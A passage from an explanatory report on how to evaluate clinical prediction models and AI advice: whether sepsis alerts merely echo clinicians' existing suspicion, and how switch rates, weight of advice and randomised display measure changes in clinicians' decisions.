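The doctor suspected sepsis before the alert and would have given antibiotics without it. An evaluator who has only the times of the alert, the antibiotics and the diagnosis would miss this, and would conclude that the model predicted sepsis 70 minutes early and prompted treatment within 15 minutes. The blood culture order was the clinician input (C), although nobody entered it as an opinion. Nobody had to program the model to use the order, because a model learns in training to give weight to whatever tends to precede sepsis in past records, and blood cultures often do.

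The usual check for data leakage would not catch this. Leakage means that a model uses information from after the moment of prediction, such as a discharge code, but here the order was already in the record at 02:20, so the model's use of it was legitimate. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, argue that valid timestamps therefore don't show that a model can warn clinicians who have not yet noticed a problem. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a model predicts death when staff disconnect the ventilator of a patient whose family has decided to withdraw care.

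### What the timing of a test reveals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much information an order for a laboratory test carries apart from the test's result. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals, covering 272 types of test, to predict whether each patient would be alive three years later. For 233 of the tests, whether the test had been ordered was associated with survival after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were usually more likely to die, but for 22 tests, including cholesterol tests typical of routine check-ups, they were less likely to.

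The researchers then compared the predictive value of each test's result with that of its timing (the hour, the weekday and the interval since the previous test of the same type). Either the result or the timing improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them. For example, doctors rarely order a white blood cell count in the middle of the night unless they think the patient is ill. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm.

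But timing is only a rough measure of suspicion. Early-morning tests are more common among hospital inpatients, which explained part of the difference, and some blood values vary naturally over the day. Agniel and colleagues also used deliberately simple models, so their results don't show that timing would predict better than test results in a model that combined many test times and results.

### Comparison with a model that sees only clinicians' actions

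If a model with access to the full record is no more accurate than one based only on what clinicians did, the full-record model may be adding little to their judgement. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, built an actions-only model from 42.9 million US hospital admissions. It received basic facts about the patient and the admission, plus everything the hospital billed for on the first day, but no test results, vital signs or notes. For example, a bill shows that a doctor ordered troponin, a blood test for heart damage, but not what the test found.

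The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They compared their AUCs with published ones for models that used full records:

| Outcome | Actions-only model | Full-record models |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
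| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long hospital stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose that a model should exceed the actions-only figures before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients. They also describe how a model that relies on orders could mislead. If a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal, the doctor may rule the condition out while the model still reports a high risk because the doctor ordered the test.

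The 0.89 reflects more than clinicians' suspicion. Facts such as age, insurance and type of admission accounted for most of the accuracy in all three tasks, and the bills included routine tests. The full-record figures also came from different patients, at only two hospitals. A fair test would run both models on the same patients.

If a model given only clinicians' actions, such as test orders, were about as accurate as the full model, that would not prove the full model relied on those actions. Doctors order tests in response to falling blood pressure or a high temperature, so a model that used only vital signs might rank patients in much the same way. A full model that was more accurate than the actions-only model could still depend on orders for most of its accuracy. A third model that receives no orders helps show how much accuracy each kind of data adds to the other.

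### Cutting off the data at the first relevant action

Another test excludes every prediction made after a clinician first acted on a suspicion. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the record-software company Epic supplied to many US hospitals. The study covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, and sepsis occurred in 4.9% of them. The researchers treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

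| Predictions included | AUC | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients alerted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Before clinicians acted, the model was no better than chance. Of the patients it flagged, 5% had sepsis, about the same share as in the whole hospital. Counting only predictions made before a blood culture was ordered reduced the AUC to 0.53, the largest drop for any single order. Counting only those made before fluids were ordered hardly changed it, reducing it to 0.61. This fits the idea that the model was picking up clinicians' suspicion, since doctors often order a blood culture when they strongly suspect an infection.

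But a cut-off also makes the task harder, because the model has less data and the patient may not yet be very ill. To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. This suggests that roughly 0.09 of the drop for Epic's model came from predicting earlier and 0.06 from reliance on orders. The split is uncertain because having less data may affect the two models differently.

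The scoring method may also have lowered the 0.47. The researchers gave each stay the highest score it reached before the cut-off, which is a common approach according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about five hours after admission, while patients without it typically stayed for 86 hours and so had many more chances to reach a high score.

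In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals train on their own patients' data. The 2024 result does not apply to this version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examined 227,091 visits and stays in four US health systems. AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before the patient met the sepsis criteria and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The new version therefore seems to detect risk before clinicians place these orders.

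Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version in shadow mode on 198,494 visits and stays in the Mass General Brigham system. They repeated the cut-off test with three definitions of sepsis and concluded that accuracy did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised it. For two of the definitions, cutting off at blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference. But those definitions already date sepsis from the first culture or antibiotic, or earlier, so the cut-off could remove almost nothing more.

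The cut-off at lactate orders was more informative. Under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model, it reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, a large drop but still far better than chance. Another measure, which reflects how many flagged patients really have sepsis, improved from 0.24 to 0.38. Most likely, the cut-off left a sicker group of patients, among whom sepsis was more common but harder to distinguish from other illnesses. Yang and colleagues warn that cut-offs change the mix of patients in this way, so the drop in AUC cannot measure how much clinicians' judgement contributed.

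A cut-off also misses suspicion that precedes the order. A worried doctor may first ask a nurse to check the patient's blood pressure more often, and the model can respond to the extra readings. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the test with earlier and later signs of suspicion, such as the first mention in a note, the first test and the first treatment. Routine orders need to be handled separately, because a lactate test that every patient receives does not show what the doctor thinks.

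Clinicians' suspicion can also enter the evaluation through the definition of the outcome. Under Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If the model correctly flags a patient whose sepsis clinicians miss and don't treat, the evaluation counts the alert as a false alarm. A model can therefore score well by predicting which patients clinicians will suspect of having sepsis.

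### How early does the alert come?

Lead time is the interval between the alert and the clinician's first relevant action. In the four systems that Wong and colleagues examined, the median lead time ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. These figures cover only patients with sepsis for whom an alert fired, at a threshold the researchers had set to catch 60% of cases. At Oregon Health & Science University, the median was 3.4 hours, but at least a quarter of the correct alerts had almost no lead time.

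A low threshold makes it easy to achieve a long lead time, and a system that flagged everyone on arrival would have the longest. At one threshold that Dutta and colleagues tested, the model flagged 21.2% of all visits and stays, and staff would have had to assess 8.7 flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Comparing lead times therefore requires comparing the number of false alarms too.

The choice of end point also matters. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes from eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert five hours before the patient meets that definition could therefore come two hours after a clinician would have started antibiotics.

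A positive lead time also doesn't show that the model was ahead of the clinician if the clinician saw the alert, because the alert may have prompted the order. That would be influence, but it would also make the model look more accurate, since the resulting culture and antibiotics help to classify the patient as a sepsis case. Running the model in shadow mode, where clinicians don't see its alerts, avoids this problem. The alerts in the study by Wong and colleagues were live, but the researchers note that sepsis rates stayed at their historical level and that an older model had already been producing alerts, which makes a large distortion less likely.

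For stronger evidence, Yang and colleagues propose asking independent reviewers when the deterioration first became recognisable. The reviewers would see only what the record contained at each moment, not the model's score or the patient's later course. Suppose they can recognise the problem at 06:00, the model raises an alert in shadow mode at 08:00 and the first relevant order follows at 11:00. The alert came three hours before the order, but the doctor may have been worried before placing it.

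### Removing suspicion from the data

Traces of orders remain in a model's input even after the orders themselves are deleted, because a test result exists only if someone ordered the test. The cancer model in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* fills in missing values for 39 laboratory measurements, but it still receives some information about which ones doctors ordered.

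The clinician's suspicion is harder to remove from notes. Dutta and colleagues mention newer sepsis models that use language models to extract information from notes, including suspicion of infection. They expect this to improve performance, and it may, but if a score rises because a doctor wrote "possible sepsis", the increase only reflects what that doctor already thought.

Researchers could test for this by running the model on each note with and without the assessment and plan, the part in which the doctor interprets the findings and decides what to do. They could then compare the scores, much as they measure echo from an opinion typed into a prompt. The rest of the note could still contain hints of the doctor's suspicion, as the chest examination did in the notes on children with respiratory disease. The assessment may also contain facts that appear nowhere else, such as a result from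 another hospital, so a drop in accuracy might not be due only to the loss of the doctor's opinion.

### Can an echo still help another clinician?

A score that repeats one doctor's suspicion may be useful to someone who doesn't know about that suspicion. If the doctor in the example finished work at 02:30, an alert could point out the patient to a colleague who had just taken over a full ward. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues see other uses for models based on clinicians' actions, such as planning staff levels. They also suggest comparing such a model with one that reads scans. If the doctor's actions imply a low risk of a blood clot in the lung but the scan model reports a high risk, somebody should look at the scan again.

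For this use, accuracy before the first suspicion matters less than whether the second clinician acts sooner or better with the score than without it. The comparison should include a plain message such as "blood culture ordered at 02:10, result pending". If that works as well as the score, the benefit comes from passing on the first clinician's suspicion, and the hospital doesn't need a prediction model to do that. The comparison should also include patients the first clinician was wrong about, because a second clinician who takes the score for independent confirmation will count the same mistaken opinion twice.

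A hospital also needs to check that its records will reflect clinicians' suspicion. Yang and colleagues point out that a model that depends on investigations may lack its most important inputs where staff are too few or too inexperienced to order those investigations, which is where help would be most valuable. They recommend running the model in shadow mode at the hospital that plans to use it, and restricting it to patients already under investigation if it works only for them.

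## How is a change in the clinician's decision measured?

Researchers can observe a change in a clinician's decision by recording the initial opinion, the advice shown next and the final decision. They can then distinguish a clinician who switched to the advice from one who already agreed with it. But people also change their answers for other reasons, and if the system echoes the clinician's input, its advice can be so close to the initial opinion that there is little left to change.

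### Switch rate, helpful changes and harmful changes

When clinicians choose between categories, such as diagnoses, the basic measure is

switch rate = cases in which the clinician adopts the advice ÷ cases in which initial opinion and advice differ

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear, nose and throat doctors to diagnose 100 images of the eardrum as showing one of two common middle ear diseases or neither. Three months later, the doctors diagnosed the same images in a new order, this time seeing an image-recognition model's diagnosis. The model received only the image, so its advice did not depend on the doctors' input. The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the advice in 499 of 1,300 pairs of readings, and they adopted the advice in 395 of these, a switch rate of 79.2%. In the other 104, they kept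 their first diagnosis 90 times and chose a third one 14 times.

Those 395 switches are only 30% of all 1,300 pairs. The review *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* describes a study in which the denominator makes a similar difference. A tumour board, a meeting of specialists who plan cancer treatment, changed its recommendation in about half of the cases in which the AI disagreed with it. Those changes made up about 15% of all cases. Echo lowers the share of all cases in which the decision changes, even if the switch rate stays the same.

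The switch rate doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. If the right answer is known, two more rates do:

helpful change rate = initially wrong decisions that become right ÷ all initially wrong decisions

harmful change rate = initially right decisions that become wrong ÷ all initially right decisions

The counts that Yi and colleagues published give these rates for the ear study:

| Doctors | Switch rate | Helpful change rate | Harmful change rate |
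|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 50 of 76 (66%) | 48 of 64 (75%) | 15 of 236 (6%) |
| 5 senior residents | 157 of 187 (84%) | 155 of 175 (89%) | 11 of 325 (3%) |
| 5 junior residents | 188 of 236 (80%) | 181 of 228 (79%) | 20 of 272 (7%) |
| All | 395 of 499 (79%) | 384 of 467 (82%) | 46 of 833 (6%) |

Yi and colleagues divided the number of helpful changes by the number of all readings. On that basis, junior residents made helpful changes in 36% of readings and professors in 16%. This gap overstates how much more responsive the juniors were to good advice, because they had many more mistakes to correct. They corrected 79% of their mistakes, and the professors corrected 75% of theirs.

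The harmful change rate is low mostly because the model was wrong on only five of the 100 images. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems, uses two more informative measures: how often people switch when they are wrong and the AI is right, and how often they keep their own answer when they are right and the AI is wrong. In the ear study, the published counts imply that doctors adopted the right diagnosis in about 85% of the cases where they had been wrong and the model was right. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their diagnosis in only about 70% of cases. Wrong advice may have led them to abandon the other 30%, although this estimate comes from fewer than 50 readings.

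Some studies can't measure harmful switching. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* tested emergency physicians on X-rays for collapsed lungs, but every AI output was correct, so a physician who always followed the AI would have had a perfect score.

### Changes that would have happened without advice

A high switch rate can occur even if nobody looks at the advice. Suppose a doctor has an 80% chance of diagnosing any image correctly on each reading, and a model is always right. On the first reading, the doctor disagrees with the model on about 20 of 100 images. On a second reading without advice, the doctor gets about 16 of those 20 right, and so appears to have switched to the model's diagnosis. The switch rate is about 80%, even though the advice had no influence.

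Counting the harmful changes reveals this. The same doctor would get 16 of the 80 initially correct images wrong on the second reading, so accuracy would remain at 80%. In the ear study, 384 diagnoses changed from wrong to right and only 46 from right to wrong, so random variation cannot explain most of the improvement. Learning could explain some of it, because every doctor read without the model first and with it three months later. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that this fixed order prevents them from fully separating the effect of learning from the effect of the model.

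The study did not give doctors a second look, a chance to revise without advice, but it gives some indication of how much their readings varied. In 33 of the 46 harmful changes, the doctor's first diagnosis was right and the model agreed with it. The advice is therefore very unlikely to have caused these changes, which Yi and colleagues attribute to normal variation between readings. These 33 changes amount to about 4% of the cases in which doctor and model were both right. The variation was probably greater where they disagreed, because those images were harder and the doctor had no advice supporting the first diagnosis.

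The same kind of change appears in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of examiners looking for early cancer in the gullet. The examiners changed five wrong decisions to right ones even though the AI's suggestion was wrong, so they cannot have got the right answer by adopting it.

With a second look, researchers can subtract these changes:

switching due to advice = switch rate with advice − switch rate on a second look without it

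The second switch rate is the share of disagreements in which clinicians switch to what the system would have advised even though they aren't shown its advice. If this rate were, hypothetically, 20% in the ear study, the advice would account for 59 of the 79 percentage points.

Clinicians can become more accurate just by answering a second time, without any advice. In *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2023), 2,941 clinicians estimated patients' risks in written cases three times. Between rounds, some saw the average estimate of a few colleagues and others saw nothing. Accuracy rose by 5.0 percentage points among those who saw their colleagues' estimates and by 2.5 among those who didn't. The advice came from people rather than an AI, but without the second group, its effect would have appeared twice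 as large as it was.

### Changed decisions after advice from GPT-4

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians would change their answers after advice from a language model. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain and answered four multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they consulted GPT-4 and could revise their answer. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. The trial randomised which patient each physician saw, but every physician received advice, so there was no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without it.

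An earlier experiment partly fills this gap. Goh and colleagues took their vignette from *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* (Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues, 2021). In that experiment, a control group watched the video two more times and answered again each time without outside information. The share choosing the treatment that guidelines recommend, immediate referral to the emergency department, rose by 1 percentage point for the white male patient and 3 points for the Black female patient, and either rise could be due to chance. Only 12% of the physicians in the GPT-4 trial got this question right at first, and many of the later gains came from it. A second look is therefore unlikely to explain much of the improvement on that question. However, the two experiments had different participants, and a small net change can hide many people switching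 in both directions.

The scores in the GPT-4 trial have the same limitation. Across 200 answers, about 35 more were right after the advice than before. That could be 35 helpful changes and no harmful ones, or 50 helpful changes and 15 harmful ones, so the switch rate and the harmful change rate can't be calculated from the scores alone.

The physicians' opinions could not affect the advice on the first two questions, because all the physicians read the same prepared response. For the last two, they typed whatever they liked, and some included their own view. One wrote "I believe that nifedipine is contraindicated" and asked whether this was correct. The advice on these two questions may therefore partly repeat what the physicians already thought.

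### Weight of advice

For a numerical decision, such as a dose, researchers can measure how far the clinician moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (D − O) ÷ (A − O)

O is the initial opinion, A is the advice and D is the final decision. A weight of 0 means the clinician kept the initial opinion, and a weight of 1 means the clinician adopted the advice exactly.

For example, suppose a doctor initially chooses a dose of 10, receives independent advice to give 20, and settles on 14. The weight on the advice is (14 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.4. If the model had received the doctor's dose first, and this had pulled its advice down to 15, a doctor who again moved 40% of the way toward the advice would choose 12.

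| | Initial dose | Advice | Final dose | Weight of advice | Change in dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent advice | 10 | 20 | 14 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Advice with echo | 10 | 15 | 12 | 0.4 | 2 |

The weight is the same, although the patient's dose changed by half as much. The weight measures how strongly a clinician responds to a given gap, and echo shrinks the gap. A study that reports only the weight can miss a large loss of influence, so it should also report the change in dose.

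Experimenters can prevent people's own input from affecting what an AI recommends by fixing the advice in advance. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) compares people's forecasts before and after advice. Some participants read that an AI was drawing on their previous rounds, but the number it recommended stayed the same. The experimenters could therefore vary whether people believed the advice was personal.

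If the advice equals the initial opinion, the weight is undefined because its denominator, the difference between the two, is zero. A small difference can make the weight misleading. Suppose the advice is 10.5 and the doctor changes the dose from 10 for an unrelated reason. The weight is 2 if the new dose is 11 and −2 if it is 9. A few such cases can dominate an average.

Leaving out cases where the advice is close or equal to the clinician's initial opinion avoids dividing by a very small number or zero, but it can distort the sample. In the invented example of 100 patients at the start of this report, advice from a model that had received the clinician's initial opinion matched that opinion in 90 cases, so an analysis of weights would cover only the other 10. In those 10, the model's advice contradicted an opinion it had received, and clinicians may respond to such cases differently.

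Advice that matches a clinician's initial opinion can also influence the decision, by reassuring a clinician who would otherwise have reconsidered. Neither the switch rate nor the weight of advice can detect this. The participants in *More Isn't Always Better* rated their confidence before and after the advice, which would reveal the reassurance. To find out whether it prevented a change of mind, researchers would also need to see how often clinicians change their minds when they take a second look at a case without advice.

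### A correlation that appears without influence

Another way to analyse numerical decisions is to correlate the change in decision, D − O, with the distance from the initial opinion to the advice, A − O. If clinicians respond to the advice, they should make larger changes when this distance is greater. But O appears in both quantities, so random variation in the initial opinion can produce a correlation even if the advice has no effect.

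Suppose a doctor would normally give a patient 10 units and never looks at the advice, which is 12. If the doctor happens to write 9 the first time and 10 the second, the change is +1 and the first dose's distance from the advice is +3. If the doctor writes 11 and then 10, the change is −1 and the distance is +1. The dose rises when the distance is larger and falls when it is smaller, even though the advice had no effect.

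To calculate the size of this false correlation, let T be the dose the doctor would normally give a particular patient, and G the true gap between that dose and the advice. Then

O = T + e₁

D = T + e₂

A = T + G

where e₁ and e₂ are independent random errors with variance σ², and G varies between patients with variance τ², independently of the errors. The advice does not appear in the formula for D, so it has no influence. Subtracting gives

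D − O = e₂ − e₁, with variance 2σ²

A − O = G − e₁, with variance τ² + σ²

The two differences have only e₁ in common, so their covariance is σ² and

correlation = σ² ÷ √(2σ²(τ² + σ²))

When the errors have the same variance as the true gap (σ² = τ²), the correlation is σ² ÷ √(4σ⁴) = 0.5. It falls to 0.32 if the error variance is a quarter of the true gap's and rises to 0.63 if it is four times the true gap's, but it cannot exceed 0.71.

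One remedy is to collect two unaided answers, O₁ and O₂, before showing the advice. Researchers can then compare the change in the clinician's answer, D − O₂, with the gap between the advice and the first answer, A − O₁. If the errors are independent, these differences share no error, so their correlation is zero when the advice has no influence. Another remedy is to have a control group answer twice without seeing the advice. Any correlation between their changes and the advice can't be due to its influence.

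The result also depends on the doctor forgetting the first answer. A doctor who remembers and repeats it makes the same error twice, so there is no change and no false correlation. When σ² = τ² and the two errors have correlation r, the false correlation is 0.5 × √(1 − r), which falls from 0.5 at r = 0 to 0.25 at r = 0.75.

### Is the radiotherapy study exposed to this problem?

In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025), thirteen clinicians decided how much radiation cancer patients should receive in each remaining session, first by themselves and then with software that recommended a dose. Nine clinicians assessed eight lung cancer patients, eight assessed nine liver cancer patients, and four did both. The correlation between the change in dose and how far the clinician's first dose was from the recommendation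 was 0.53 for lung cancer and 0.60 for liver cancer. Niraula and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the AI influenced the clinicians.

Both figures are close to the 0.5 that can arise without any influence, so it matters whether the clinicians saw their earlier answers. The page with the recommendation didn't show the first dose, and clinicians couldn't go back to it. But that page came immediately after the unaided one, for the same patient, so most of them probably remembered what they had entered.

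The data suggest that clinicians didn't work out each dose afresh. They left the dose unchanged in 43% of the lung decisions and 53% of the liver decisions, and two clinicians changed none of their lung doses. Exact repeats would otherwise have been less common, even allowing for a preference for round numbers. By the formula above, errors alone could produce correlations of 0.53 and 0.60 only if the errors were fully independent and their variance was about 1.3 and 2.6 times that of the true gap. The shared term may therefore have inflated the correlations, but it probably doesn't fully explain them.

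Another result does not depend on the shared term. After the advice, different clinicians' doses for the same patient became more similar. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.22 for lung cancer and from 0.16 to 0.26 for liver cancer. A shared recommendation would bring doses closer together in a way that random errors would not. However, the ranges of uncertainty overlap widely, and clinicians might also have converged because they thought about each case for longer. The study can't exclude this because clinicians did not also reconsider the cases without the advice.

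It is also unclear which part of the advice influenced the decision. The software displayed the predicted chances of tumour control and of side effects for every possible dose. One clinician lowered a liver dose from 7 to 4 gray (the unit of radiation dose) when the recommendation was 4.2, which gives a weight of advice of 1.07. The clinician commented that the predicted tumour control was nearly identical at every dose. The prediction may therefore have mattered more than the recommendation.

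### Partial use of advice

A treatment plan often has several parts, and a clinician may accept one and change another. To capture this in the sepsis experiment described earlier, Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the plans on a grid. One axis had four fluid choices: a drug to remove fluid, no fluid, up to a litre, or more than a litre. The other had three vasopressor choices: none, one or several. Most of the remaining options were conditional, such as starting a vasopressor only if fluids failed.

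An adjacent plan was one step from the recommended plan on one side of the grid and identical on the other. The physicians who received a single recommendation chose as follows:

| | Recommended plan | Adjacent plan | Any other plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 8.0% | 33.3% | 58.7% |
| With the recommendation | 26.8% | 33.2% | 40.0% |

On average, the advice seems to have had no effect on the share of adjacent plans, because two opposite shifts offset each other. When the recommendation was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%, presumably because physicians chose the recommended plan itself. When it was poor, the share seemed to rise, as noted earlier. The difference between these two shifts was much too large to attribute to chance.

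A yes-or-no measure would classify 73.2% of the aided decisions as "advice not followed". For example, a physician might intend to give more than a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, receive a recommendation for no fluid and several vasopressors, and decide on no fluid and one vasopressor. The physician has moved three of the four steps from the original plan to the recommended one, but the decision would count as a rejection. Such decisions were not unusual, because physicians tended to accept the recommendation about fluids and adjust the one about vasopressors.

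Partial use also appeared to help protect patients from poor advice. Physicians with the recommendation chose a plan that an expert panel had rated as the best available in 56.3% of cases. Always following the recommendation would have lowered this to 31.8%. When the advice was poor, plans adjacent to the recommended one were far more likely to be among the best than plans further away. But physicians without the recommendation chose a best-rated plan in 47.1% of cases, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

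The grid cannot show whether an individual physician moved towards the advice, because the physicians made only one decision per case and there was no initial opinion to compare it with. A third of unaided decisions were also adjacent, so a physician who chose an adjacent plan might have chosen it without the advice. The experiment shows how the advice shifted the group's choices, but calculating a switch rate or weight of advice would require each physician's initial plan.

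Researchers must also decide in advance which direction of change counts as influence. Another group of physicians in the experiment received a list of plans to avoid. When the list wrongly included a good plan, the share of physicians who chose a listed plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. This drop counts as influence because the advice was to avoid the listed plans.

An AI system may influence clinicians without steering them towards any particular plan. One participant reported spending more time on the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". A physician who thinks harder but keeps the same plan has a switch rate of zero, so the switch rate misses this kind of influence.

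### Does writing down an initial opinion change the result?

Before-and-after measures require clinicians to commit to an initial decision before they see the advice. If this makes them less willing to change their minds, studies that use these measures will underestimate how much the same advice would influence decisions in a clinic where nobody asks for an initial opinion.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of showing an AI's assessment to 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight entered provisional answers first, then revealed the AI's assessment and could revise. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the second.

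The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's assessment rarely changed their answers. They revised 70 of 10,560, equal to about 5% of the number on which they had initially disagreed with the AI. These revisions raised their agreement with it by only about 0.6 percentage points, to 89%, so they must have agreed in roughly 88% of cases beforehand. The radiologists who saw the assessment immediately agreed in 91%. The estimated effect is therefore less than one point when the first group's answers are compared before and after, but two to three points when the two groups are compared. With so few radiologists and such small differences, these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that committing to an answer first can hide much of the AI's influence.

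Fogliato and colleagues also compared findings just above and just below the confidence level at which the AI displayed a red flag. The AI was almost equally confident about these findings, so a jump at that level in how often radiologists reported them might be due to the flag. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the flags immediately and 11 for those who answered before seeing them. But the radiologists who answered first made so few revisions that much of their jump probably existed before they saw any flags. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better guide to the extra influence of early advice than the 24 points.

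Less influence from the AI helped accuracy in some cases and hurt it in others. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice were slightly less accurate than those who did not when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and slightly more accurate when it was wrong (66% against 62%). They seem to have been less responsive to the AI in general rather than better at recognising its mistakes.

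This reluctance may arise because reopening a finished assessment takes effort, or because people don't like to reverse a decision they have already made. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) mention the same difficulty in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* when they discuss why recommendations can fail to influence experts who have already formed a judgement. Of the earlier experiments with lay people that Fogliato and colleagues review, one found that people relied less on wrong advice when they answered before seeing it, and another found no difference.

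More recent studies show that giving an initial answer doesn't always stop people from changing it. The physicians in the chest pain trial had answered before GPT-4 responded, and so had the AI-second group in the Tool to Teammate trial, yet both groups revised their answers substantially. However, revising one answer about one patient is easier than reconsidering 33 findings on each of 40 X-rays, and many of the chest pain answers were wrong to begin with.

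Letting clinicians see their initial answers may also affect whether they change them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists assessed mammograms alone, then reassessed them four weeks later with an AI's help and their original answers visible. The paper calls this reassessment in an "anchored" setting rather than independent reading. Showing the first answer reduces the random differences that inflate switch rates and correlations, but it may also encourage people to stick to that answer. Hiding it for months, as in the ear study, may weaken that tendency but allows more random differences. To measure the effect of committing to an initial opinion, researchers could ask only a random half of clinicians for one, then show the advice to a random half of each group.

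## What would the clinician have decided without the advice?

Researchers can measure the average influence of advice without knowing anyone's initial opinion by showing or hiding the advice at random. Clinicians don't have to commit to an answer first, so this design also avoids the reluctance to change an answer that seems to have affected the veterinary radiologists.

### What random display can identify

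A system could read a clinician's draft plan, produce advice, and then either show that advice or only store it, according to a coin toss. The toss does not depend on the patient or on what the clinician thinks or typed, so with enough cases, the two groups will have nearly the same mix of patients, opinions and drafts, even if nobody recorded them. If decisions match the advice more often in the group where it was shown, seeing it caused the difference.

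Echo doesn't bias this comparison. It reduces the advice's influence, and the experiment correctly measures the reduced influence. In the invented example of 100 patients, 95 decisions matched the input-informed advice, and 90 would still have matched if the software had hidden that advice, so the advice changed 95 − 90 = 5 decisions. The independent advice changed 75 − 50 = 25.

The system also has to produce and store advice for the cases where it is hidden from the clinician. Without that record, researchers can compare how often each group ordered a scan or made a mistake, but not how often each group's decisions matched the advice.

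Advice from earlier cases can also affect decisions in cases where the advice is hidden. A doctor who has read fifty alerts about missing blood pressure readings may take the reading in the next case without an alert, and the comparison will then understate the advice's influence. Many trials therefore randomise clinicians instead of cases. This makes the estimate less precise, because 10,000 patients treated by 100 clinicians provide less information than 10,000 independent decisions.

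### How many decisions changed?

Suppose that 70% of decisions match the advice when clinicians see it and 55% match when they don't. The net effect is 15 percentage points, but the number of changed decisions could be much larger. Let a be the share of decisions that match only if the clinician sees the advice, and b the share that match only if the clinician doesn't. Then

a − b = 70% − 55% = 15%

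Since b can't be negative, a is at least 15%. It is at most 45%, because only 45% of decisions fail to match without the advice and so could move to it. These are the two extremes, per 100 decisions:

| | Fewest moved to the advice | Most moved to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Match whether or not the clinician sees the advice | 55 | 25 |
| Match only with the advice (a) | 15 | 45 |
| Match only without the advice (b) | 0 | 30 |
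| Match in neither case | 30 | 0 |

Both columns produce 70 matches with the advice and 55 without it, so the experiment cannot distinguish them. The advice changes 15 decisions in one column and 75 in the other, where 30 of the changes are away from the advice. That would be worrying if the advice is usually right. Some of the changes may also be ordinary inconsistency in how clinicians decide.

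With m₁ for the share of matches when clinicians see the advice and m₀ for the share when they don't, the general limits are

smallest a = the larger of 0 and m₁ − m₀

largest a = the smaller of m₁ and 1 − m₀

In the Dane County bail trial, by Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues, the share of decisions that matched the recommendation rose from 69.9% to 75.5%. This net rise leaves the same uncertainty. Ignoring sampling error, between 5.6% and 30.1% of decisions may have changed to match the recommendation, and up to 24.5% may have changed to differ from it.

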